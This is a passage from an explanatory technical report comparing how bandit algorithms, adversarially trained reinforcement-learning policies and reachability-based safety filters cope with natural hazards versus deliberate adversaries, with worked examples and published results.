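With fixed odds, the worse arm's total loss exceeds the better arm's by about Δt after t rounds. The formula then gives the worse arm a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). When the gap is 0.1, that is about 1 in 100 at round 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 at round 1,000,000. Each use of the worse arm adds Δ to the loss on average, so the expected extra loss is about 1/(Δt) in round t and (ln T)/Δ over T rounds. This is the logarithmic growth that UCB1 achieves. If an opponent keeps the two totals close together,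 neither probability becomes small, and the algorithm keeps mixing the arms as Exp3 would.

For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, Zimmert and Seldin's bounds, including constants, guarantee a regret of at most about 750 with fixed odds and 5,660 in the adversarial setting. With fixed odds, a refined version of the algorithm has long-run regret within a factor of two of the best possible. In *Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously*, Zimmert, Luo and Wei (2019) extend the approach to choosing several arms at once and observe that the elaborate tests in earlier algorithms were unnecessary.

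Zimmert and Seldin also ran simulations of up to ten million rounds. When the odds were fixed, the refined Tsallis-INF came a close second to Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. In another test, the average losses of all the arms rose and fell together, but the gap between the best arm and the rest stayed the same. The regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds in this test, while that of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically.

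The losses in that test followed a fixed schedule that did not react to the algorithms, so by this report's definitions the schedule is a natural hazard. It was as if both streets became dangerous every winter while North Street always stayed slightly safer. UCB1 can choose the wrong street because it compares averages collected at different times, so a street it tried mostly in summer looks safer than it is. A method built to withstand opponents can therefore also be useful against a natural hazard that changes over time.

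Not knowing the setting is still a disadvantage for anyone who cares about a single run. The Tsallis-INF guarantees are for pseudo-regret, which averages over many runs, so lucky runs can offset unlucky ones. Zimmert and Seldin cite Auer and Chiang's proof that no algorithm can have both the best possible pseudo-regret under fixed odds and the best possible guarantee against an adversary that holds with high probability in each run.

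### Random rewards that an attacker has altered

Real data may be mostly random with a little tampering. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud. A website learns which advertisements to show by counting clicks. A competitor's bot can make an advertisement appear repeatedly without clicking on it, so that the advertisement seems to interest nobody.

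In this model, the rewards in each round are random, and an attacker may then alter them. C is the largest change in each round, summed over all rounds. Algorithms like UCB1 are vulnerable because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations. An attacker who alters a number of early rounds proportional to log T can make the best arm look so bad that the algorithm never tests it properly again. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) shows that an attacker can also choose which arm UCB1 will settle on, with total alteration that again grows only like log T.

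Lykouris and colleagues' remedy is to run several learners, or layers, side by side. A fast layer handles most rounds and soon settles on one arm. Slower layers handle fewer rounds, chosen at random, so they receive fewer altered ones. If 500 rounds were altered, a layer that handles one round in a hundred would receive only five of them on average. When a slow layer rejects an arm, the faster layers must drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need C as an input, and its regret grows in proportion to C.

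Tsallis-INF handles tampering without any layers. Under tampering, its pseudo-regret is of the order of (log T)/Δ + √(C · (log T)/Δ). With a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and constants left out, this gives 138 with no tampering, about 510 when C is 1,000, and about 1,310 when C is 10,000. The figure for arbitrary rewards was 1,000, so an attacker who can fully alter 1% of the rounds removes the benefit of mostly fixed odds.

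### From bandits to Markov decision processes

A bandit problem has no states, so today's choice of street doesn't affect where the robot is tomorrow. Extending the results to richer problems used to require a new algorithm each time. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) shows how to convert many existing algorithms that have only an adversarial guarantee into ones that do well in both settings.

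Their method picks one action as the candidate for best. In each round, a small controller algorithm either takes that action or runs the original algorithm, which chooses among the other actions. If the candidate is good, the original algorithm rarely runs and gets little data. The controller therefore gives the original algorithm a bonus, so that poor results from too little data don't rule it out. The method also requires an original algorithm whose regret rises only gradually as its data becomes scarcer.

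An outer loop checks whether the candidate is the right one. If another action accounts for at least half the choices, and the current run is at least twice as long as the last, that action becomes the new candidate and the learning restarts. With fixed odds, the best action eventually becomes the permanent candidate. The doubling keeps restarts few, but it also means the method needs a single best action, because if two were equally good, it might never settle on either.

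Dann and colleagues apply a version of this to tabular Markov decision processes, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table. If an opponent sets the losses, the regret grows as the square root of the best policy's total loss, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the losses are random, it grows only as a power of log T.

The opponent in such results usually controls the losses but not the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving between states. A thief could increase the robot's losses on a street but could not move the robot elsewhere. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which deals with occasionally extreme losses, notes that low regret is impossible in general if an opponent fully controls the transitions. Algorithms can still have guarantees that weaken as the opponent's control increases.

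Other recent work changes what the learner observes. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) considers learners that see only the total loss from a sequence of actions. In *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026), several agents face different losses and share information only by exchanging messages. The agents can still achieve logarithmic regret when the odds are fixed, and close to the best possible regret in the adversarial setting.

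### How the opponent would have reacted

Standard regret compares the learner's rewards with what another action would have earned in the same rounds if the other side had behaved exactly as it did. This comparison makes sense for a storm, but it can be badly misleading when the other side reacts to the learner's actions.

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow gate every day, and each can push ahead or yield. If both yield, they take turns and each scores 0.6. If both push, each scores 0.2. If only one pushes, it scores 1 and the other scores 0. One robot yields on the first day and then copies what the other did the day before.

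If the first robot always pushes, it earns 1 on the first day and 0.2 on every later day, because the other robot responds by pushing too. Its standard regret is zero, since yielding to a robot that pushes would have earned nothing. But if it had always yielded, the other robot would have yielded too, and it would have earned 0.6 a day. Over 1,000 days, pushing earns about 201 and yielding earns 600, yet an algorithm that learned to push would look perfect by standard regret.

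Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a measure called policy regret to deal with this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). It compares the learner's total with what the learner would have earned if it had followed the alternative from the start and the other side had reacted to that. The robot that always pushes has a policy regret of about 399.

Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that responds to one particular first action by imposing the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does next. The learner's standard regret is zero because all its later options are equally bad, but a different first action would have avoided all the losses.

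A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds. The learner divides time into batches longer than the opponent's memory, repeats one action throughout each batch, and learns only from the batch's average. With 100-day batches, the robot at the gate would average 0.21 when it pushed for a batch after yielding for one, and 0.59 when it yielded for a batch after pushing for one, so it could learn that yielding is better. With suitable batch lengths, policy regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the standard regret of Exp3. Learning is therefore slower against an opponent that reacts, even if its memory is short.

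Policy regret also gives a different result for the thief who predicted UCB1's choices. If the thief had fixed the ambushes in advance, always using the better street really would have saved half the meals. But if the thief followed the robots each day, a company that always used North Street would have lost every meal there, and UCB1's policy regret would be zero.

### Errors that end the experiment

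Both kinds of regret depend only on total losses, and the guarantees assume that the loss in any single round never exceeds a fixed amount. A bandit algorithm has to try the worse street to learn that it is worse. The company can accept this when it risks losing a meal, but not when it risks a person's life or the whole fleet.

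## Training against a simulated opponent to withstand natural change

Engineers often train a robot's control policy in a computer simulation first, where mistakes that would be fatal in reality hurt no one. But simulators never match reality exactly. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, the real robot may carry a heavier load, and real wind comes in gusts. One way to prepare a policy for these natural hazards is to train it against a simulated opponent that tries to make it fail. If this works, defences learned against an adversary can also help against nature.

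The main alternative is domain randomisation, which randomly varies simulator features such as friction and mass during training. The designer has to choose those features and their ranges in advance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argue that nobody can list every way in which a simulator might differ from the world. With a simulated opponent, the designer only has to specify how it can interfere.

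### From worst-case control to a learned opponent

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. Let w be the disturbance at each moment, such as the force of the wind on a drone, and let y be the resulting error, such as the drone's distance from its course. The engineer looks for the controller with the smallest value of:

the maximum over w of Σ‖y‖² / Σ‖w‖², summed over time

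If this maximum is 4, the total squared error can never exceed four times the total square of the disturbance. The limit holds for every pattern of wind, so a controller designed against an imaginary opponent also works in real weather. Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Taming the Adversary* that such methods give strong guarantees but are practical only for fairly simple systems.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces the idea's use in reinforcement learning to Morimoto and Doya, who added an opponent to training in 2005. Pinto and colleagues extended it to neural networks. They treat simulator errors as missing forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force pushing back against the robot's feet.

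Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains a policy μ for the robot and a policy ν for an opponent that applies forces to chosen points, such as the feet. At each step, both observe the same state and act at the same time. The game is zero-sum, because the opponent's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. If R is the robot's expected total reward, the aim is to:

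maximise over μ: the minimum over ν of R(μ, ν)

Solving this exactly would take far too long, so RARL alternates between the two policies:

1. Start with random policies for both sides.
2. Hold the opponent's policy fixed. Run the simulation repeatedly and update the robot's policy to increase its reward.
3. Hold the robot's policy fixed. Run the simulation repeatedly and update the opponent's policy to reduce the robot's reward.
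4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle.

The engineer also has to limit the opponent's force. If the limit is zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training. If it is too high, the opponent can always stop the robot, and the robot learns nothing useful.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah" with one front and one back leg. For each, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points. They then varied the machines' mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed constant during training. The RARL policies performed better than ordinary ones at most combinations of mass and friction.

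The RARL policies also scored higher on average in four of the five tasks when nothing had changed. In the two-site example, planning for an attacker increased the expected loss from chance, but training against an opponent did not seem to worsen performance in unchanged conditions. Pinto and colleagues compare the opponent to a method that makes a learner practise the examples it gets wrong. The benefit was smaller in later experiments. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) report in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* that, without disturbances, RARL and ordinary training had nearly equal scores on the hopper (0.79 and 0.78) and the walker (0.84 and 0.85), and RARL did slightly worse on the half-cheetah (0.72 and 0.77).

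### Learning one opponent's habits

A policy can come to depend on the opponent it trained against. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an opponent supplies a side wind. If the opponent always blows from the north at a certain spot, the robot learns to push north there. When the opponent is gone, the robot still pushes north at that spot and may fall over.

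Making the opponent's force more random doesn't help much. The robot can still counteract a force that varies a little, and if the force varies a lot, the robot learns that gusts cancel out. In both cases, it fails to learn that a strong, steady wind might come from either side.

To address this, Vinitsky and colleagues train the robot against several opponents, each with a different random starting point, and pick one at random for each training run. If the robot learns to push north everywhere to counter one opponent, another that blows from the south will do well against it, so the robot has to learn to walk in a way that works against both.

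Their opponents added commands to the robot's own, up to a quarter of its maximum. The first test varied mass and friction, and eight further tests gave different parts of the body different amounts of friction. For comparison, they trained another policy by domain randomisation, using the same range of masses and frictions as the first test. The table shows the change in average reward compared with ordinary training.

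| Machine and test | One opponent | Three opponents | Five opponents | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first test | −7% | +73% | +71% | +125% |
| Hopper, further tests | +93% | +238% | +231% | +246% |
| Half-cheetah, first test | −1% | +4% | +12% | −32% |
| Half-cheetah, further tests | +1% | +8% | +15% | −35% |
| Four-legged "ant", first test | 0% | +2% | +2% | +6% |
| Four-legged "ant", further tests | +10% | +13% | +10% | +24% |

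Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that training against a single opponent can reduce robustness. Their evidence is thin, mainly the 7% fall for the hopper, and the same policies nearly doubled the hopper's reward in the further tests. Training against a single opponent therefore looks unreliable rather than harmful. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL did better in the original experiments because Pinto's team had carefully chosen where the opponent could push.

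Their stronger evidence comes from swapping opponents between training runs. Policies trained against one opponent did well against it but very badly against opponents from other runs. Policies trained against three opponents generally did well against all of them.

Adding opponents doesn't always help, because each one gets a smaller share of the training. The hopper's results improved with up to three opponents and began to decline with more. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the population method scored 0.43 on the undisturbed walker, about half of RARL's score.

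The half-cheetah results show that domain randomisation can also fail. It maximises average reward, and the policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of its performance in other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

### When nature makes different moves

Every simulated opponent has a limited set of moves, and natural changes may fall outside it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this with policies that play Atari games from screen images. Some had only ordinary training, while others had been trained with SA-DDQN or RADIAL to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to make them choose a bad action. Korkmaz then altered the images in ways that didn't depend on the policy, such as changing the brightness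 or rotating them slightly.

The difference was clearest when brightness changed. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's value almost completely destroyed the adversarially trained policies' performance but hardly affected the ordinary ones. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained policies were also weaker across a wide range of contrast, rotation and image-compression settings.

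The results at fixed settings are more mixed. Rotating or shifting the picture ruined every policy's score. Korkmaz had already used the same settings to defeat ordinary policies, so the adversarially trained ones had little room to do worse. One kind of adversarial training did help against blurring. In the game BankHeist, the ordinary policy lost 98% of its score, while the SA-DDQN policy lost less than 1%. The RADIAL policy, which was also adversarially trained, lost about as much as the ordinary one.

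Korkmaz's explanation is that the opponent's pixel changes add fine detail to the picture, while a change in brightness affects broad areas. Training against one kind of change may leave a policy more vulnerable to the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because SA-DDQN and RADIAL both train against small pixel changes but had very different results with blur.

Lee and Lee found a similar mismatch in a physical task where a cart has to keep a pole upright. They trained 20 policies with each method and tested them with a constant sideways force on the pole and with changed masses. The table shows the average cost, so lower is better. The last row is Lee and Lee's own method, which discourages the opponent from using excessive force.

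| Training | No change | Strongest force | Hardest masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL opponent applying forces | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Restrained opponent applying forces | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Training with random masses gave the best result when masses changed and the worst when a force acted on the pole. Training against the RARL opponent gave results close to those of ordinary training in both tests, slightly better under the force and slightly worse with the hardest masses.

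Training against a simulated opponent can help a system withstand a natural change, but it may help less than simulating that change directly. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) simulated a drone carrying a load on a cable. In the test, the load and cable length were twice their training maximums, and random disturbances could be twice as strong as in training. The drone crashed in 40% of flights after ordinary training, 25% after training against an opponent (RARL) and 12% after training under randomly varied conditions (domain randomisation).

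The result can reverse when both methods use the same disturbances. *Keep on Going* (2025) trained walking policies for humanoid robots against either random disturbances or an opponent, with the same kinds of disturbance and the same limits for both. The policies trained against the opponent performed better, whether or not the test included disturbances. An opponent may therefore be better than random sampling at finding the difficult cases within a given range, but it can't find cases outside that range.

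### Impossible mazes and the regret objective

An opponent can also design the whole training environment. In unsupervised environment design, developers leave some features open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and a program fills them in. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* compares three kinds of designer, which correspond to the three rules for choosing described earlier. Domain randomisation places blocks at random, treating every layout as equally likely, and rarely produces anything like a maze. A minimax designer gains whenever the agent does badly, so it can wall off the goal, and the agent then learns nothing because it fails whatever it does.

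The third designer uses regret. Its method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), sends a second agent through each maze. The designer's reward is the second agent's best result minus the average result of the agent in training. In theory, the regret should be measured against the best possible result, but that is usually unknown, so the second agent's result takes its place. Some invented rewards show how the two designers differ:

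| Maze | Agent in training | Second agent | Best possible | Minimax designer's reward | PAIRED designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Winding path | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Very long path | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax designer does equally well with the very long path and the walled-off goal, but the agent might eventually learn to solve the long path, whereas it can never reach a walled-off goal. The PAIRED designer gains nothing from walling off the goal, because the second agent fails too, and chooses the winding path instead. Once the agent in training has learned that maze, the designer has to find a harder one. The difficulty rises gradually because agents get more reward for finishing quickly, so the designer gains most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and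 the agent in training can't.

Minimising the largest regret also has a theoretical advantage over the minimax rule. Suppose that some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences within either group. A policy that minimises its largest regret will then also succeed wherever success is possible. The minimax rule does not guarantee this. If success is impossible in one environment, every policy has the same worst case, so the rule does not favour a policy that succeeds in the others.

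In zero-shot transfer tests on two difficult human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with a minimax designer did so in 10% and 0%, and those trained by domain randomisation never did. In another experiment, an opponent twisted the joints of the simulated hopper. Over 300 rounds of training, the opponent's strength rose from a tenth of the hopper's to equal the hopper's. At full strength, the minimax opponent drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, and the resulting policy did badly when mass and friction changed. PAIRED kept the task possible and produced a more robust policy.

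PAIRED is no longer the usual way to use regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which concerns agents that learn the wrong goal, uses methods that alternate between training on a store of environments with high estimated regret and looking for new ones to add. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods tend to outperform learned designers like PAIRED, but also shows that they fail in large environments, where random generation rarely produces anything useful.

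Estimating regret is difficult too. The very long path in the table has a true regret of 0.6, but PAIRED estimates it as zero because neither agent can solve it yet. Mead and colleagues find that other common estimates also miss the hardest solvable environments, such as mazes where the agent must find a key to open a door. Their own estimate is better at finding these, but it relies on the agent's predictions of its future reward, which may be too optimistic in an impossible maze. They therefore give any maze the agent has never solved a score of zero, which suggests that even designers that use regret may need protection against impossible tasks.

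### Restraining the opponent

Other researchers keep the minimax approach but make the opponent less extreme. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller. If its opponent can create physically impossible conditions, the controller has to give up some performance in real conditions to handle impossible ones. Their method trains several opponents and maximises the average result against the worst few, rather than the result against the single worst. To test each finished policy, they trained new opponents to defeat it. On the walker, their method scored 0.68 against these opponents, compared with 0.34 for RARL and 0.36 for ordinary training, and it did about as well as both when there was no disturbance.

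Lee and Lee adapt the ratio from H-infinity control. Their opponent maximises the robot's total cost divided by the total squared force. Doubling the force quadruples the divisor, so it benefits the opponent only if the cost more than quadruples. The method has no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures the ratio for one learned opponent instead of the worst possible disturbance.

Restraining the opponent in this way helped little with the single pole but much more with a double pole, which falls more easily. Under a constant force of 4, policies trained with the restrained opponent fell in 8% of runs, compared with at least 54% for the main alternatives, including RARL. These policies also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses, even though the opponent had only applied forces and never changed the masses. The exception was a light lower section with a heavy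 upper one, where the policies' cost was nearly four times that of the best method. Training with random pushes also beat RARL in most of the double-pole tests, so training against an unrestrained opponent can be worse than training without one.

Kim and Sreenath's method uses a collection of simulators with different physical properties and trains more on those where the policy does badly. If a simulator's starting weight is ρ and the policy's estimated future reward in it is h, its new weight is proportional to:

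ρ × exp(−βh)

A larger β puts more weight on the simulators with the lowest estimated rewards. If three simulators start with equal weights and have estimated rewards of 10, 8 and 2, a β of 0.1 changes their weights to about 22%, 27% and 50%. A pure minimax method would give all the weight to the last one. Kim and Sreenath set β by limiting how far the weights can move from their starting values, and they limit pessimism about the outcome of each action in a similar way. With this method, the drone did not crash in the test with the heavier load, and it followed its course about as accurately as the ordinary policy did in familiar conditions. The method needs more computation for each training step.

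### When an opponent can stand in for nature

An opponent needs enough strength to imitate the natural change. Suppose that a cart on a level track has mass m and a motor that pushes with force F. If the mass changes to m′, the cart accelerates as if it still had mass m but something had added a force of:

F × (m/m′ − 1)

A cart that is 30% heavier behaves like the original with a drag equal to 23% of the motor's force, while one that is 30% lighter behaves like the original with an extra push equal to 43% of that force. When the motor is at full power, an opponent limited to a quarter of its force can imitate the heavier cart but not the lighter one. Vinitsky and colleagues used this limit and acknowledge that their opponents may have been unable to represent the changes tested.

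To imitate a cart with half the mass, the opponent must be strong enough to add a push equal to the motor's force, F. An opponent that strong can also push the other way and cancel out the motor. Changing the mass in the simulator is therefore an easier way to prepare for large changes in mass.

A simulated opponent can change its push at every step, while a heavy load stays constant for the whole trip. The opponent is therefore probably a better model of gusts than of loads, and a policy trained against such an opponent may be more cautious than a steady load requires.

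Engineers who know what will vary and can simulate it may not need an opponent, as long as they choose the ranges of variation well. An opponent is more useful when they can't list the possible changes, or when the dangerous combinations are so rare that random sampling would miss them. Such training is more likely to work if the task remains possible and the policy trains against several different opponents.

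A high reward against the training opponent is weak evidence of robustness, because that opponent may be weak or predictable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses two tests. One removes the opponent and varies mass and friction, while the other trains a new opponent against the finished policy. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that newer methods can do well in the first kind of test without losing performance in the original conditions, though its policies got worse when the cart beneath a balanced pole became very heavy. A policy that will face both natural hazards and real adversaries should have to pass both tests.

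## Exploring safely when harm may be accidental or deliberate

A robot that learns in the real world instead of a simulator may break itself or hurt someone the first time it tries a bad action. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error when some mistakes can't be undone.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an early method that lets a robot explore an unfamiliar map only where it is likely enough to be able to return. In tests on simple grids, an agent that had to be certain of returning avoided the area where it had most to learn, while one that accepted some risk went there. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) describes three tasks for a safe agent: estimate pessimistically which policies are safe, improve only within that set, and expand the set as evidence comes in.

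Expanding the set means treating uneventful trials as evidence of safety, which is more reasonable for natural hazards than for adversaries. A month without accidents on a street is good evidence that it has few dangerous potholes, but weaker evidence that it has few thieves, because thieves may be waiting for a more valuable delivery.

### A limit on average cost

The usual model for safe learning is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c to the ordinary model, so that each step brings both a reward and a cost. The cost might be 1 whenever the system enters a harmful state and 0 otherwise. The aim is to:

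maximise over π: the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ

subject to: the expected value of Σ γᵗ cₜ ≤ κ

Here, π is the policy, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and κ is a limit the designer sets. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) counts a policy as safe if its expected cost is below κ.

Suppose a delivery robot has a quick way to cross a busy road. In one crossing in 100, low sun dazzles its camera and it pulls out in front of a car, which counts as 10 units of harm. The average harm is 0.1 per crossing, so the quick way is acceptable if the limit is 0.1. Someone who wants to stop the deliveries could dazzle the camera at every crossing. The average harm would then be 10, a hundred times the limit, even though the robot's policy and the danger of a dazzled crossing had not changed. The limit applies to average harm, which depends on how often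 the camera is dazzled, and the attacker controls that frequency.

Maximising reward also uses up any safety margin. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove that if breaking the safety limit would bring more reward, the best permitted policy is, on average, exactly at the limit. Even a weak opponent may then be able to push the policy over the limit.

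### Attacks on what the system observes

Liu and colleagues tested this with attackers that slightly altered a policy's observations but not the world itself. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and received penalties for crossing them or speeding. A policy trained to keep penalties within a limit had an average penalty of 0.16 without an attack and 184 when an attacker chose the alterations that increased penalties most. A policy trained with random noise in its observations had no penalty without an attack, but it also reached 184 under attack.

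Another attacker chose alterations that increased the car's reward, and it did just as much damage. Any policy that earns more reward than the best permitted policy must break the cost limit, so an attacker can cause harm by steering the car toward higher reward. The ordinary policy's reward rose from 561 to 625 under this attack, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement.

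Training against the cost-raising attacker kept the car's average cost close to zero under both attacks. Without an attack, the car's reward was about 10% lower than the ordinary policy's. The reduction was 40% when the car had to drive in a circle and 56% when a drone had to fly in one.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with chosen attacks in similar tasks. One attacker could build up its alterations over successive steps. The paper's method, also called TCRL, estimates the worst cost such an attacker could cause and trains the policy to keep that estimate below the limit. It also makes the rewards harder for an attacker to predict. The table shows results for a ball that has to move fast between boundaries, averaged over 50 runs for each of 10 random starting points.

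| Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise | Cost, cost-raising attack | Cost, attack that builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 1,132 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 241.5 |
| With random noise | 1,120 | 0 | 0.2 | 141.4 | 140.4 |
| Against the cost-raising attacker | 1,008 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 29.3 |
| TCRL | 1,032 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

The policy trained with random noise seemed very safe until an attacker chose the noise. Under the cost-raising attack, it did much worse than the policy trained without noise, though the order was reversed in a similar task with a car. Training against one attacker gave only partial protection against the other.

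These methods assume a limit on the size of each alteration. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also assumes that the agent has access to this limit, or an upper bound on it, while learning, and excludes larger alterations from its threat model. A real attacker may exceed the limit.

### Safety as a game against the disturbance

A designer can require the system to stay safe whatever the disturbance does, instead of limiting average harm. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe for all time, as *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) explains. When the method includes disturbances, *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes it as a zero-sum game between a safety agent and an adversary.

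Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with zero or less meaning failure. Let s′ be the state that follows when the system takes action a and the disturbance is d. The value function V satisfies:

V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and [the maximum over a of the minimum over d of V(s′)]

For a system with few enough states to list, a computer can find the safe set by elimination:

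1. Mark every failure state.
2. Mark any state where, whatever the system does, some disturbance leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

V is positive in the states that remain unmarked. A safety filter allows a learner's proposed action if V would stay positive under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action available. The learner can experiment freely away from the boundary because the filter takes over before failure becomes unavoidable.

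This guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities or motives. If the designer allows for sideways pushes of up to 50 newtons, the filter can handle a 50-newton push from the wind or from a vandal, but it isn't guaranteed to handle a 60-newton push from either.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 50 points per dimension has 125,000 states in three dimensions and about 10¹⁷ in ten. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) did this for problems with up to 80 dimensions, and its filter also prevented collisions on a physical radio-controlled car. But the approximation can be wrong, so a learned filter doesn't have the absolute guarantee of an exact one.

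### How hard might the car in front brake?

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If v is the speed, ρ the reaction time, b the rear car's braking and B the lead car's hardest braking, the rear car needs a gap of:

vρ + v²/2b − v²/2B

If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap has to be 10 + 33.3 − 33.3 = 10 m. If it may brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 m. If the rear car leaves only 10 m and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², they will collide with a speed difference of about 7 m/s.

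The formula is a simple case of the reachability game. The lead car's braking is the disturbance, and a safety filter would brake when the gap shrinks to the limit. The formula compares only where the cars stop. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that this isn't enough if the rear car has better brakes. If the lead car brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a negative gap, but the rear car still needs 1.5 m to avoid hitting the lead car while both are moving.

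Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for self-driving cars, is stricter because it assumes the rear car may accelerate until it reacts. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the two gaps become 13.7 m and 22 m.

The extra 8.3 m reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 5 m long, the maximum falls from 4,800 cars an hour with 10 m gaps to about 3,100 with 18.3 m gaps. Longer gaps also invite other drivers to cut in, and the car then has to drop back. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the safe distance to any assumed pattern of braking by the two cars, to prevent accidents without reducing traffic flow. A milder assumption about the lead car's braking allows a shorter gap, but that gap is safe only if the lead car brakes as assumed.

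Most drivers brake at 8 m/s² only in an emergency, such as when a child runs into the road. Someone staging a crash for the insurance money would instead wait until another car was too close behind, so a car known to leave a 10 m gap would be an attractive target. The fraudster could also wait for a slippery patch. If wet leaves reduce the rear car's braking to 5 m/s² while the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 25 m.

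According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the values in these rules come from traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. Laws and customs are a reasonable guide to how ordinary drivers brake, but a fraudster can ignore them. A limit based on tyre grip holds for both, because no driver can brake harder than the tyres allow. Better brakes would also help in either case, since a rear car that can also brake at 8 needs a gap of only 10 m. A dashboard camera might deter the fraudster more easily than the longer gap, but it would do nothing about the child.

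### Learning the bound from data

Engineers often don't know the largest possible disturbance, so they have to estimate it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) estimates a disturbance bound for each state from observations and uses these bounds in the reachability game. Each bound holds only with a chosen probability.

Many newer methods use conformal prediction, which sets a bound by ranking past measurements. Suppose a car has recorded the hardest braking by the vehicle in front on each of 99 trips, and the 95th value, counting from the gentlest, is 6 m/s². Then there is at least a 95% chance that braking on the next trip won't exceed 6 m/s². This requires the trips to be exchangeable, meaning the new one could swap places with any recorded one without changing the odds. A trip behind a fraudster isn't exchangeable with 99 ordinary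 trips, so the 95% guarantee doesn't apply to it.

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) makes the same distinction for robot arms. The guarantee is absolute if the limit on how fast the disturbance can change is known in advance, but probabilistic and dependent on exchangeability if that limit is estimated. Conditions can change even without an adversary. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that the data often come from exploratory trials run before the final controller exists, so the robot may later face different situations. *From Space to Time* (2025) points out that a filter that assumes the same bound everywhere can fail when disturbances vary by location.

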